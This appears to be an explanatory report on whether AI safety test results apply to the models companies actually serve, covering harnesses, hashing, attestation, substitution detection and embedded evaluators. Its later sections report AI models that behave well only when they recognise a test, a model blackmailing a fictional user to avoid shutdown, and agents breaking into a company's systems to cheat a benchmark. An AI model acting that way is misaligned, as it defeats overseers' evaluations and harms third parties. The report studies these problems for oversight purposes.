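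| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer stores each number | Rounding to save memory causes more errors |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | An edit removes a safety instruction |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks each token, mainly through a number called *temperature* | A higher temperature makes rare bad answers more common |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run code | A model that could only describe an attack can now carry it out |
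| Surrounding software | Manages the model's memory and the steps of a task | Better memory lets the model finish tasks it failed in the test |
| Safety filters and routing | Block requests or send them to another model | A filter that was on during the test is off for some customers |

Some of these items have already changed on live services without customers' knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. If only the prompt changed, checking the weights would not have detected the change.

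Not every item has to match exactly. Many services let customers choose the sampling temperature, for example, so the record would give a permitted range, as an engineering drawing gives a tolerance. The evaluator would have to decide which part of the range to test.

### One model with two scores

The software around a model can greatly change its test results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. In September 2026 its operator, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its task. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a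 setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 percentage points with maximum effort in both and 80 with low effort. If a record included the Standard harness but not the effort setting, the score could be anywhere from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. A reader also couldn't assume that more effort raises the score, since Astra did worse in that harness with low effort than with none.

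OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even so, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the improvement was still very large, but part of the reported gap came from the harness.

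Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

Tests for dangerous abilities also need a harness. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that could complete 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If the harness mattered as much for those tasks as it did for the puzzles, the same weights could score 63 percent in the evaluator's laboratory and nearly 100 percent in a customer's office. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore use the strongest harness available, but customers can build better ones later. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning tools for the games. No developer can predict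 every harness that customers will invent, so a test report can only list the ones it covers.

### One set of weights sold as two products

Comparing weights could not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, because their weights are identical, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of them. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

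Anthropic tested Mythos to show what the model can do if somebody gets past Fable's safeguards, and Fable to show what ordinary customers experience. This is sensible as long as readers know which model was tested, and Anthropic says that each section of the card identifies it. The card is less clear about Mythos's own safeguards. Its summary describes "more permissive safeguards", while its explanation of the tests says that Mythos "has no safeguards". Readers therefore can't be sure that the tested version is exactly the one that vetted customers receive.

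The system prompt also affects how a model behaves. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that writes its own prompt may not get that benefit.

Some answers can even come from different weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the previous version, Fable 5, automatically passed certain risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This substitution was public and meant to improve safety, but a full record for Fable 5 would have to identify both models and the rule for switching between them.

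### A leaderboard entry that was not the released model

Two different models can also share one name. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and cited a score that ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement noted, not the downloadable model. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

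This case resembles that of the device makers who had their best assembly workers build the test articles. If the leaderboard had published a hash of the weights behind each entry, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that its files differed from the ones tested, but finding out how much the difference mattered would still have required a new test.

### From a test report to a running server

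A developer could tie a test report to a running service in three steps.

1. **Hash the files.** A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If one bit of the weights changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The evaluator computes the hashes of the tested files and puts them in the report.
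2. **Sign a manifest.** The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for AI models in April 2025. A developer could include files for the system prompt, settings and filters as well as the weights.
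3. **Get an attestation from the server.** Some processors can run software in an *enclave*, a protected area that even the server's owner cannot read or alter. The chip measures the software that starts in the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. That software can then hash the model it loads and include the result in a signed statement, called an attestation.

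In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues combined these ideas in a working prototype. The developer and the auditor first check that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result.

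When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, a new enclave compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ. Customers receive each answer with an attestation that links the answer to the question, the model and the test result. The method guards against mistakes as well as fraud, since an employee who accidentally loaded last month's version would get an error.

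| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Two files are identical | Whether the server uses that file |
| Signed manifest | The holder of the key approved this exact list | Whether the list is complete and true, and what the server runs |
| Attestation | The enclave loaded this software and this model | Whether the chip is secure, and what filters or routing outside the enclave do |

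None of this evidence shows that the test was sound. An attested model could behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

Anyone relying on an enclave must also trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the process on several makers' hardware, so that customers can choose which attestation to trust. But each extra system is another place where somebody might steal the weights.

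### What attestation costs

In the prototype, a small Llama model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubles that processor's cost. The prototype was also about 110 times slower than the GPU.

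Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, because the enclaves in the prototype could not use GPUs. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran another small Llama model on one such GPU, an Nvidia H100, with the mode on and off. Protection reduced throughput by 15 percent when the GPU handled one request at a time, but by only 3 percent when it handled 64 at once, as a busy service would. With losses this small, attestation looks practical for models that fit on one GPU. However, the largest models need many GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected mode did not support this.

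Limited memory also meant that the prototype had to use a copy of the model with its numbers rounded to four bits. The rounded copy answered 51 percent of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 59 percent for the more precise version on a GPU, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in. The system can attest that a rounded copy came from a particular original, but not that the copy is equally safe. A developer that tests one version and serves the other needs evidence that the two are equivalent.

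A *zero-knowledge proof* does not require trusting a chip maker. It proves mathematically that a particular set of weights produced a result, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. Developers could use these proofs for test results as well as individual answers, but the calculations are extremely slow. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by an image-recognition network. At that speed, a test with 500 predictions would take about two weeks, and a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. Methods have improved since 2022, but Schnabl and colleagues still describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs.

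### Testing a service from the outside

Most services offer no attestation, so an outsider has to judge the model by its answers, usually obtained through an *API*, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Asking the model for its name helps little, because the system prompt can tell it to give a different one. Testers also can't expect an honest service to give exactly the same answers as their own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to copies of the same models on their own computers, with random sampling turned off, and the answers never matched exactly. Small differences in chips and software can change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer.

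Gao and colleagues therefore compare groups of answers. In their simulations, they used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a trusted copy of the model. They counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree noticeably more than answers from different sources, the two sources probably differ. To see how large a gap chance could produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the gap each time.

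With that number of answers, the test had a median *power* of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included rounding the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting mild rounding, from 32 bits to 16.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 of them. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate they had set, they would expect to flag fewer than one by chance. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the flagged services differed from Meta's weights about as much as a completely different model would. Every service from Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded that company.

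A service can be flagged because of rounded weights or a mistake in the sampling settings, so a flag does not prove cheating. A pass means only that the test found no difference, and one may still exist. The FDA's old test for generic drugs had the same weakness.

A provider that wants to cheat can make detection much harder by mixing in answers from the original model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from a rounded version of it. When 20 percent came from the rounded version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would flag an honest service. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

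### Newer tests for partial substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. Harmless choices, such as a different temperature, tend to make all the answers more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few very surprising ones. The method therefore corrects for the overall shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

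If a provider diverts 10 percent of requests to a substitute and the tester sends 200, about 20 answers will come from the substitute. In one of the study's set-ups, the tester flags the service if more than five of the 200 answers are odd, so the test can still detect the substitution when most of the substitute's answers look normal.

The researchers tried their method on 26 services they classed as honest, and none triggered a false alarm more than 6.9 percent of the time. When a tenth of requests were diverted to a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The test used ordinary user requests, which a provider would find hard to recognise as a test, and the 200 answers cost less than 16 cents. But when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, in one set-up, the test detected it at most 7 percent of the time, even when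 the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. A developer that kept an old version running might therefore go undetected.

The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 percent of trials with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. These flags are false alarms if the test is meant to check only the weights, but they are correct if the system prompt belongs in the configuration record.

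Mei and colleagues' method requires the weights of the claimed model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. Customers of closed models can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, an approach that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) formalises. An evaluator could send the service a set of prompts on the day of a safety test, record its answers, and repeat the prompts every hour afterwards.

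Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in served models cheaply by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply and recording the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. In experiments with small models, this method detected changes as slight as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. Chauvin's team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers, or roughly one per service per year.

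These readings show a change, but not whether it was in the weights, the software or the chips. They also require the service to return the probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, did so. A provider that doesn't want to be monitored can turn the feature off.

Substitution seems most common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 academic papers had used resellers that don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its typical answers to chosen questions. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers caution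 that a fingerprint can support a claim of substitution but not prove it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and also estimates the share of requests a reseller diverts.

Harmfulness scores measured through the resellers ranged from below the official score to nearly twice as high. A researcher who tests a model through such a service may publish a safety result about a different model.

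### When the service varies and nobody meant to change the model

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A wrong setting on other servers occasionally put characters from another language, such as Thai, into English answers. A compiler fault sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand.

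A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. An attestation might not have helped either, because a chip will attest to faulty software if that is the approved version. The faults were closer to uneven production than to a redesign, because Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and the quality of customers' answers depended on which servers handled their requests.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16 percent in the worst hour. A random sample of 59 requests would have had about a 38 percent chance of including a misrouted request at the lower rate, and would almost certainly have included one at the higher rate. A tester might still not have noticed, because many misrouted requests got a reasonable answer. The sample would also have had to cover many customers, because once a customer's request went to the wrong kind of server,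 their later requests were likely to go there too.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem while users were complaining about it. The company explained that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users had found faulty. It promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers customers use.

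## How far the methods carry over to AI assessments

Hashes and attestations can help establish whether a served AI model is the one that evaluators tested. They don't settle whether a developer should have to keep the two the same. The argument that it should, borrowed from aircraft and medicines, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assessments inform decisions about releasing a model.
2. A result holds only for the system that evaluators tested.
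3. Systems change between the test and the release.
4. Developers should therefore test the configuration they ship, or show that it is equivalent to the one tested.

### Objections to the argument

Developers use assessments in this way. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes developers repeatedly testing and fixing a model before deciding whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes developers weighing the remaining risk before they deploy a model or train it further.

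Critics object that the assessments are too weak for this role. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. If the evidence is that weak, good records show only that a poor test was run on the right model. Developers need sound tests as well as a link to the product, because better tests would achieve little if customers received a different model.

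The second premise is too strong. Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model, so it did not depend on the deployed model being identical to the tested one. This reasoning works if risk rises with capability, as it plausibly does for hacking.

It works less well for a model's willingness to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares an older and a newer model from each of nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. The rate of misbehavior rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The argument needs only the more modest premise that a result does not cover a different system unless somebody can explain why it should.

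The evidence for the third premise is good. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers and seven companies that host models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply. None of the nine developers published enough for an outsider to confirm that a served model was the one in its safety report. That last finding is about disclosure, so it does not show how often a change mattered.

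Many changes are harmless or make a model safer. If a developer had to finish a full retest before blocking a newly discovered way around its safeguards, the delay could do more harm than the change. This is a good reason to sort changes by their likely effect, as drug regulators do. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels:

- **A large shift in abilities or refusals** would require a full re-evaluation.
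- **A measurable drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts** would require updated documentation.
- **Any change to a component**, such as the system prompt or a filter, would require a logged disclosure within a set time.

Under this scheme, the developer could close the loophole at once, record the change, and repeat the full tests only if the model's behaviour had changed a lot.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating each update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including its memory, tools and workflows. However, the deployed configuration can be the wrong one for measuring dangerous abilities, because its safeguards may hide them.

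Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability scores as the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. As Abraham and Bucknall note, this leaves a gap in the link between the test results and the served model. But the highest score is a more useful estimate of the worst case than the served model's score alone.

### How many runs it takes to show equivalence

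In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The first version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*), and a later version finished it in 6 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave its partners the later version, which the first assessment had not covered.

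The success rate doubled, but an approximate 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +65 percentage points. Because that range includes both zero and very large differences, the test shows neither that the versions differ nor that they are the same. If two identical models each had a 45 percent chance of success and made ten attempts, their totals would differ by three or more about one time in four.

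AISI treats the result as a real improvement. It has further evidence for this, since the later version completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because if the earlier version had made ten attempts and failed them all, chance alone would produce a split this favourable to the later version about one time in ten.

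As in a bioequivalence trial, the whole 90 percent interval must lie inside a margin that the evaluators chose in advance. For two identical models with success rate *p* and a margin *m*, the number of independent runs each model needs is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

The first number sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of wrongly declaring two models equivalent. The second gives an 80 percent chance of correctly declaring them equivalent when they are identical.

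| What the evaluator wants to show | Success rate of both versions | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| They differ by less than 10 points | 50% | about 430 |
| They differ by less than 5 points | 50% | about 1,700 |
| The new version succeeds less than 5 points more often | 50% | about 1,240 |
| They differ by less than 1 point | 1% | about 1,700 |

The third row needs fewer runs because the evaluator only has to rule out a change for the worse. Every row still needs far more than ten. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 1,700 attempts could use 170 billion tokens per version. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $170,000, which a large developer could afford for a major release but hardly for every update.

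Evaluators can save runs by giving both versions the same varied set of tasks and comparing them task by task. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy. Typically, one was right and the other wrong on 12 percent of the questions. At that rate, about 410 tasks would be enough for a 5-point margin. Singh's tables give lower numbers because his formula provides only about 60 percent power, not the stated 80, when the models are equally good. The correct numbers are about 39 percent higher than his.

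Pairing would not have helped AISI much, because it ran one long task repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, two of its runs will have different outcomes half the time. AISI can learn more from each run by counting the steps completed than by recording only success or failure, just as engineers learn more by measuring the gap in a pump housing than by checking whether the pump leaks. The first version completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps.

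### Choosing the margin

A margin that suits one purpose can be useless for another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the better and worse groups of models in the study were 30 to 48 points apart. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to compare a model's scores in the two languages. All 12 models compared counted as equivalent, although four showed statistically detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

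Neither margin would be safe for a rare but serious failure. If a model helped with dangerous requests 1 percent of the time and an update raised this to 5 percent, the change would fall within a 5-point margin even though the model failed five times as often. Evaluators need to set the margin according to the harm, which is difficult when nobody has agreed how much harm is acceptable.

Developers often skip this step. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. He says the claims are impossible to check, but he does not call any of them false.

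### Looking for a cheap substitute test

An AI developer would like a quick test, similar to the dissolution test for tablets, that shows whether an update could have changed the result of an expensive one.

An overall score on a standard benchmark, the obvious measure of conformity, can hide large changes. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a small model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions but differed on 17.7 percent of them, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Scores also depend on the marking. When Singh re-marked the same text with a different program for extracting the final answer, the reported accuracy rose from 23 to 57 percent.

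A fingerprint taken from a model's answers to fixed prompts can show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters.

To validate a substitute test, researchers would need to run it and the original test on many pairs of model versions. They could then look for a level of drift below which the original test's result stayed within the margin, and check that level on 59 randomly chosen updates, as in the sampling plan for parts. Confirming each update would take hundreds or thousands of runs of the original test, so developers would probably have to share the work.

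It is unclear whether anyone has done this for tests of dangerous abilities. Abraham and Bucknall offer their drift thresholds only as examples and leave the calibration unresolved. They also warn that developers may tune models to keep the fingerprint steady while other behaviour changes. Even a validated substitute could fail on a new kind of update, just as results from the 150 mg bupropion tablet failed to predict those from the 300 mg one.

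### What is different about AI

AI developers have an easier task than manufacturers in one respect, because they can copy weights exactly, whereas worn tools can make one manufactured article weaker than the next. Faulty servers can still cause uneven quality, but most mismatches between the tested and deployed versions should come from deliberate changes. Good records can reveal those changes, and one retest can cover every copy of the new version.

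Setting a pass mark is harder. Regulators have set numerical limits for wing strength and for the blood levels a generic drug produces. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation has no comparable thresholds. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Without a pass mark, an evaluator can measure how much an update changed a score but can't tell whether the new score is still acceptable.

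Rapid releases also make assessment difficult, because a long test may finish after the developer has replaced the model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests repeating only the parts of an evaluation that an update affects. Evaluators can often reuse the tasks and scoring rules but need new evidence about the model's answers. Even when releases come too fast for partial retesting, evaluators can't assume that the old evidence applies to the new model.

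Several authors nevertheless want to borrow from aviation. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US agency that would approve the most powerful models in stages, based on the FAA's type certification. Before training, a developer would predict the model's scores at several points, with a tolerance for each, and the agency would compare the predictions with the results. *Certified Safe* recognises that a company might deploy "an entirely different model from the one regulators approved". But the agency would regulate the model rather than the systems built from it, so it could miss the large effects of a harness.

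Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also takes the FAA as a model. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory third-party tests of powerful models in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and for government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic would have to comply with such a law, which makes the proposal somewhat more credible, but large developers could also afford the cost more easily than new competitors.

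Other papers support a more limited use of these methods for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends documentation and outside checks like those for avionics software, but points out that AI models may gain abilities nobody foresaw and can be dangerous during development. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), aviation's rules for documents carry over to the documents that govern an AI system's behaviour, but not to the system itself. None of the documents it examines states what would make that document out of date.

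*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI benchmarks and car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics well enough to expect that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a similar theory of which variables control an AI model's output, so a good benchmark score may be weak evidence of how the model will perform in daily use.

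This is a strong objection to extending AI results beyond the conditions tested, but not to all testing. Regulators approve medicines based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work, but those trials measure a drug's effect in people who have the disease. An AI evaluator who wants similar assurance needs tasks that resemble real use and a model that behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

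### Models that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test. An AI model might learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it, and comparing the tested and deployed weights would not reveal this, because they would be identical.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of its ordinary tasks. It recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those, so evaluators measure a rate of 0.2 percent. The next version misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 99 tests in 100, so the measured rate drops to 0.02 percent and the model looks ten times safer. Running more of the same tests would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

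AI agents can respond to being scored. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The incident is only indirect evidence that agents might behave well during an assessment to hide a fault, because these agents were cheating to raise a score.

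Evaluators can look for test recognition by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test. If the model behaves worse without the clues, the result with them was too favourable. Many evaluations lack such comparisons. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report on tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. The report found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions.

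Missing controls can also make a model look worse than it is. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept adjusting the scenario until they got it. The result shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but to estimate how likely it is to do so, they would also need scenarios that gave it other options.

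Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems, as road tests did for diesel cars. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions, both in tests and during internal work. It will also assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If OpenAI could not, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that the models had made no such attempts.

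### Safety margins instead of exact identity

An AI developer could accept that its models will keep changing and leave a safety margin for the changes, as aircraft designers do when they make a wing stronger than any normal flight requires. It would strengthen its safeguards well before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and repeat its tests often enough to notice when a model was getting close.

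Some developers already plan to work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of testing more often, or adjusting its alert threshold, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The policy doesn't specify the direction of the adjustment, but lowering the threshold would restore the buffer. The review scores the framework at just 25 percent for explaining how it allows for improvements made after training, and recommends more detail on how the company sizes the buffer.

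It is difficult to decide how far below the dangerous level to set an alert, because the rate of progress can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a developer that set its alert at half the dangerous length would have had eight months' warning. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would have shortened the warning by the same amount. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

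The test must also measure how close a model is to the limit. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in one AISI test suite on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says the cap and its simple harness understate what the models can do. Once a model gets everything right, further improvement no longer raises its score, so the evaluator needs harder tasks to measure the remaining margin.

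A margin is most useful for abilities that grow fairly steadily. It gives much less protection against changes in the model's behaviour, since one edit to a system prompt can remove a refusal entirely. Evaluators still need to record which version produced each score, because otherwise they can't calculate how fast the scores are rising. But a margin removes the need to prove that two versions are equivalent after every small update, which is a large saving when tests are expensive.

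### Who does the checking

Outsiders who want to test a model may need the developer's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly do so. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise. Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide reported that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

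The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

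That month OpenAI also dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices. They have nearly the same access as its own risk staff, except to customer data, legal advice, the design of the models and a few other categories, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove passages in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

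OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. They can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI decides what each team needs to see.

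| Who checks | Employer | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff who act for the FAA | Boeing | Can refuse an aircraft's certificate |
| FAA inspectors at Boeing's factories | US government | Can refuse an aircraft's certificate |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR | None reported |
| Apollo staff at OpenAI | Apollo | None reported |

The embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's delegates, because the company they examine does not employ them. But they have less power than either the delegates or the FAA's inspectors. They can publish a warning, while an FAA inspector can keep an aircraft on the ground. They also work at the companies' invitation, and no law obliges a company to renew it after an unfavourable report.

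Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get large teams and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Six is a small number, but the FAA had only five inspectors on the whole 737 line when the door plug lost its bolts.

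With access to the right internal records, embedded evaluators could quickly check whether the weights, prompts and filters on the servers are the ones that were tested, by comparing their hashes. No outsider can do this, and it would cost much less than the repeat inspections that aircraft makers complain about. The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI concern whether models might work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, so they do not cover this check.
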